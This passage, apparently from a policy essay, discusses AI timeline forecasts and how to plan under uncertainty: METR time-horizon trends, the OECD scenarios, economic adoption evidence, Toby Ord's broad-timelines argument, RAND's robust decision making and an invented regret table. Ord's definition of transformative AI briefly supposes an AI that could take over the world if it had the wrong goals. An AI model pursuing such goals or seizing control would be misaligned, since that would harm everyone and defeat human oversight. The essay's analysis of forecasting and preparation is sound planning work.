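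Forecasts have also moved later. During 2025 the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" moved from roughly 2031 to 2033, at about the same time as Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back. Forecasters who respond to evidence should move their dates later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one, but these shifts could also be overreactions. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have included it in the current forecast.

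### Which OECD scenario the evidence favours

Starting from a 2-hour time horizon in October 2025, the growth rules in the OECD's four scenarios all give a horizon between 4 and 4.5 hours for June 2026. METR's lowest estimate for the best model it tested that month was 11.3 hours. All four scenarios were too low, by much more than they differed from one another.

Some of this comes from the starting point. On METR's newer task suite, GPT-5 already had a horizon of about 3.5 hours in August 2025. Restarting the scenarios from there gives 7 hours for June 2026 if progress stalls and between 8.8 and 9.7 hours in the other three scenarios, which is fairly close to 11.3 given how imprecise the measurement is. But those three figures are too close together for the data to distinguish them, so the level of the horizon is almost no help in judging whether progress is slowing, continuing or accelerating.

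The doubling time is more informative. It stays at seven months in "Progress continues", while estimates for recent models are closer to four. In "Progress accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the doubling time falls from seven months to four after about 30 months, in the spring of 2028. By those estimates, AI is already improving on software tasks at a pace that the fastest scenario reaches a year and a half from now. If doublings kept taking four months from GPT-5's level, the horizon would reach about 40 working years by mid-2030, much closer to the accelerating scenario than to any other.

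This differs from the evidence available when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If task length triples in a year, it doubles every seven or eight months, which fits "Progress continues" well.

Evidence from outside software is weaker and points to slower progress. The scenarios describe AI in general, including its ability to work without close supervision, but Hong's tests of ordinary office work and the company data Naam collected both show much lower performance than the benchmarks suggest. A forecaster assigning weights now would have good reason to move some from the stall and the slowdown to the acceleration, but less reason to do so for physical or loosely defined work than for programming. None of the four main scenarios describes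 such uneven progress across kinds of work.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would leave the economic effects uncertain. They describe four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products and changing organisations to benefit from them. In one of their examples, American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

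On this view, a longer time horizon shows what a model can do on a test, but a hospital or bank also has to know how often the model fails, who is liable and how work must change to accommodate it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They don't dispute that benchmark scores have risen quickly, so a correct forecast of METR's trend isn't evidence against their view.

The number of AI users has grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account might suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people use it only lightly. They cite a 2024 survey that found about 40% of American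 adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Revenue is harder to dismiss, since customers presumably pay for something useful. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecast that the leading company would be earning revenue at a rate of $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. thezvi, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a yearly rate of $67 billion, so AI 2027 was too cautious on this measure. Second Thoughts describes the revenue as extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as the benchmarks imply.

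In the first years, there was little direct evidence that AI affected jobs or pay. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. The study shows that wide adoption can come well before economic effects. Since those chatbots were far less capable than today's systems, it doesn't show how long the delay will last.

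METR's November finding concerns a different part of the economy, the AI companies themselves. These companies can adopt their own models immediately, understand them better than anyone else and face few outside rules about using them for research, so Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles should matter least there. A doubling of the pace at AI companies is therefore weak evidence about hospitals or banks. But if faster research soon produced systems that could themselves reorganise the work in such institutions, that would be a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

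Some sceptics have written down what they expect, which makes this easier to test. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a response to the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that at the end of 2027 nothing especially frightening will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The second prediction may already be in dispute, depending on whether AI that helps people improve the next model counts. A prediction that named a measure and a level, such as that METR's estimate of AI's contribution will stay below 2, would be much easier to judge.

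## Predicting and planning

People who favour scenarios often claim that a weighted set of them predicts better than a trend model, and that working through them leads to better plans. Past records can't settle the first claim because so few scenario sets came with weights. Working through scenarios can lead to better plans even if a weighted set predicts no better than a trend model.

### A worse forecast and a better decision

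Suppose a sudden wave of AI job losses would cost a government $10 billion, and preparations costing $1 billion would prevent the whole loss. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a wave is above 10%. Suppose the true chance is 20%, but a trend forecaster puts it at 8% and officials who have worked through several scenarios put it at 40%.

The trend forecaster has the better expected log score, −0.57 against the scenario forecaster's −0.59. But a government that believed the trend forecaster's 8% would not prepare, and its expected loss would be $2 billion. If it believed the scenario forecaster's 40%, it would prepare, at a cost of only $1 billion.

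The officials have overestimated an unlikely outcome, as Tetlock found people do after scenario exercises. The error is harmless here because both 20% and 40% are above 10%, the threshold at which preparing becomes worthwhile. If the preparations cost $3 billion instead, the threshold would be 30%, and the officials' estimate would lead the government to overspend. A forecasting error affects a decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

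A planner who knows the true probabilities and uses them to choose the best option on a list cannot do better, on average, by using other probabilities. Scenarios could still help by adding options that an accurate probability of fast progress would not suggest. For example, officials who imagine a million bookkeepers losing their jobs within a year may notice that the benefits office could not process the claims, and design a simpler emergency payment.

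### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues for planning across a wide range of dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. He is concerned with transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His argument has four main premises:

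1. Well-informed people continue to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and nobody has good grounds for being confident that one group is right.
2. Many of these forecasters give wide ranges themselves.
3. The uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is very close, when there will be time only for hasty measures.
4. Early and late arrival call for different actions.

Ord concludes from the first two premises that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. All four premises together imply that people should start preparing now for the whole range.

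The disagreement is large. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of this gap arises because they were forecasting different milestones. One reply to Ord makes a similar point about his definition, since AI might become able to take over years before or after it doubles the pace of research. A labour ministry and a security agency may therefore need forecasts of different events.

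Ord's best example of a wide range is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term.

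| Term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore a 65% chance that AI arrives before it (28%) or after it (37%). If AI arrives during the current term, a law that takes effect in 2030 will be too late, and the government will have to rely on the staff and powers it already has.

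A plan for the most likely timeline could also be badly outdated if AI arrives later. Ord suggests that by 2035 a crash may have removed today's leading AI companies, and China may have responded to American export controls by building a strong chip industry. High unemployment could have made voters much more supportive of regulation. He therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to depend less on the details of today's politics and technology.

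The percentages are probably out of date, since by November Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved to 2027. That is a different milestone, but he would presumably now give the current term more than 28%. The change supports Ord's advice, because a planner who had ignored the current term in March as only the second most likely would have lost eight months of preparation.

Ord also warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

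### How much work should aim at early arrival

Ord thinks that governments and academics prepare too little for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting late arrival. Some respondents accept his wide range of dates but still want most AI safety work to focus on early arrival. One respondent gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also argue that early arrival is more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then.

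The same respondent expects work that prepares for AI to come early to remain useful if it comes late, while work that prepares for a late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Researchers who design an emergency test for dangerous AI systems this year can keep improving it for another decade if AI comes late. A doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in 2032 can't help if AI comes in 2028.

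A simple model shows how much this difference matters. Let p be the chance of early arrival. Early-focused work is worth 1 if AI arrives early and a if it arrives late. Late-focused work is worth b if AI arrives early and V if it arrives late. Early-focused work is better on average if

p + (1 − p)a > pb + (1 − p)V.

Suppose p is 28%, b is 0.1 and V is 1. Early-focused work is then better if a is above 0.65. So it can be right to focus on early arrival even if it is fairly unlikely, provided the work keeps about two-thirds of its value if arrival is late. But if late-focused work has time to grow and V is 2, a would have to be above 1.65, which means early-focused work would have to be more valuable if arrival is late than if it is early.

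Ord argues for long-term projects mainly by arguing that V is high. New research fields, organisations and movements can keep growing for years. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was hardly a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that V can be large, but Ord chose projects that succeeded, so they don't show how large it usually is.

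Some ideas also take a long time to find. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they were destroying nuclear bombers. Someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people reach this sort of solution only after thinking about a problem for years.

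A long project may finish too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it keeps half. If the book would otherwise be worth twice as much as the best quick project, it is worth 1.6 times as much on Ord's forecast and the same amount on the 50% forecast.

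Ord admits that this calculation leaves out how few people work on AI safety now compared with the number he expects later. An extra person may therefore achieve more today, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

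The right balance may also depend on who is deciding. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely AI is to arrive at each date and how much a given effort would achieve if it did. It suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should lean towards early dates, while funders should lean towards about 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well. The note is explicitly rough and some of its numbers are guesses, but the distinction is sensible because researchers can't save this year's working time for later, as donors can with money.

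### Starting from the plan

The research organisation RAND developed robust decision making as a method for choosing a plan under "deep uncertainty", when people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

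Analysts conventionally make a forecast and then find the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reverses the order. Planners first agree on their goals, possible plans and main uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and search the results for conditions that make it fail. The planners change the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

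RAND applied the method to a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had not considered climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected, including the cost of any shortages. The plan did reasonably well unless three conditions occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

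The agency then considered checking supply and demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. This alone cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage early, which reduced the number to 25.

These counts aren't probabilities, since they depend on which conditions the analysts chose to vary and by how much.

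The method can also reveal an assumption that determines the answer. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that helped insurers cover losses from very large terrorist attacks. Two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without the programme, Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after an attack. RAND's analysts tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100% of the losses and found that renewal would save money under most of their assumptions.

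Lempert and colleagues report that the water agency won support for its new plan even from people who doubted climate change, and that the insurance analysis influenced Congress, which renewed the programme. This is evidence that the method can help people agree, but it comes from its developers and doesn't show that the chosen plans cost less in the end than the plans people would otherwise have chosen.

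### A regret table for three arrival dates

One way to compare plans across futures is by their regret. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best available plan for that future:

regret of plan i in future j = Cᵢⱼ − (the lowest cost of any plan in future j)

In an invented example, a government is preparing for AI that can do most office work. It can rush, spending heavily now on retraining and income support. It can stage its response, building a small programme now and expanding it when agreed indicators show faster progress. Or it can wait until that AI arrives. The table gives each plan's total cost in billions of dollars, including the harm it fails to prevent, with the regret in brackets.

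| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 20 (0) | 30 (10) | 50 (40) | 40 |
| Staged | 50 (30) | 20 (0) | 30 (20) | 30 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 60 (40) | 10 (0) | 80 |

If the government can tolerate a regret of up to $35 billion, only the staged plan is acceptable for all three dates. Its largest regret is also smaller than any other plan's, so the government would choose it under the minimax regret rule. The government doesn't need any probabilities to reach this result.

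Considering probabilities can change which plan to choose. The next table gives the expected cost of each plan under three sets of probabilities. The first set uses the figures from Kokotajlo's forecast, with all the later terms combined.

| Chances of 2028, 2032 and 2045 | Rush | Staged | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 35%, 37% | 34.6 | 32.1 | 52.7 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 27.0 | 39.5 | 76.5 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 45.5 | 29.5 | 22.0 |

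Each set of chances makes a different plan cheapest, but the result is close for the first set. If the chance of arrival in 2032 stays at 35%, rushing becomes better than the staged plan once the chance of arrival in 2028 rises above 33%, an increase of little more than five points. A planner who used Kokotajlo's March figures without checking the break-even point could easily have missed how small a change would reverse the choice.

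Knowing the break-even point also makes disagreement easier to handle. Officials who put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 30% can both support the staged plan without settling which figure is right. If their estimates are 20% and 60%, the disagreement affects the decision, and evidence that would narrow it is worth looking for.

Minimax regret still requires some judgement about likelihood, because planners must choose which futures to include. If the government leaves out 2045 because it seems too distant, the largest regret for rushing falls from 40 to 10, and rushing becomes the best plan. A very unlikely future can also determine the choice if one plan does badly enough in it.

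### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to find the best plan for one predicted date. They want planners to focus, as defence planners do, on plausible futures that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific AGI dates as weak ones. A planner could therefore use a trend model to forecast the supply of chips, and several scenarios for what developers will achieve with them.

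They recommend investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. They also want governments to base different policies on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, but governments have to set up the programmes in advance, since new benefit systems take years of legislation and administration.

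A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues take this seriously but acknowledge that over-preparing can do harm too. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go towards present problems. Early regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and restrict defensive uses of AI. Some of the harm would be hard to measure, since nobody can count the research that people decided not to do. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of spending.

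Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that work reasonably well in many futures. This resembles robust decision making, but they don't test particular policies across a range of futures to find where each fails. They admit that if AGI arrives within the next few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. In the regret table, the staged plan likewise does worst when AI arrives in 2028. A government that follows their advice would therefore also need some measures it could use within months.

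### When one trend forecast is enough

Many decisions don't need a set of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues accept that making a forecast and acting on it works well when the forecast is accurate and uncontroversial. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared several decision methods using a simple model of a lake that too much pollution could permanently damage. They found that robust strategies may be preferable to the calculated optimum when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. If a planner has only two options, or most of the uncertainty is ordinary noise, the extra work may achieve little.

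A single trend is most useful over short periods. METR's shortest and longest doubling times, 89 and 196 days, give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 1.5 after 90 days and about 100 after three years. A company choosing an AI system for the next quarter can probably use either trend, but a government planning for 2029 would take a large risk by relying on one.

How well a trend has performed in tests also matters. With the rounded inputs used earlier, the random-walk formula gives a 95% range for the price of solar modules in one year of about 67% to 122% of today's price. A city that would buy the same number of panels at any price in that range can rely on the trend forecast. Hindcasts of unit costs broadly support such ranges, but METR's trend has no comparable record of tests.

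An inaccurate forecast does less harm if the decision based on it is easy to reverse. A company that buys a monthly AI subscription because it expects rapid progress can cancel if progress stalls. If it lays off its experienced programmers for the same reason, it may not be able to hire them back. It could use the same trend forecast for both decisions, but before laying anyone off it should also plan for a stall in progress.
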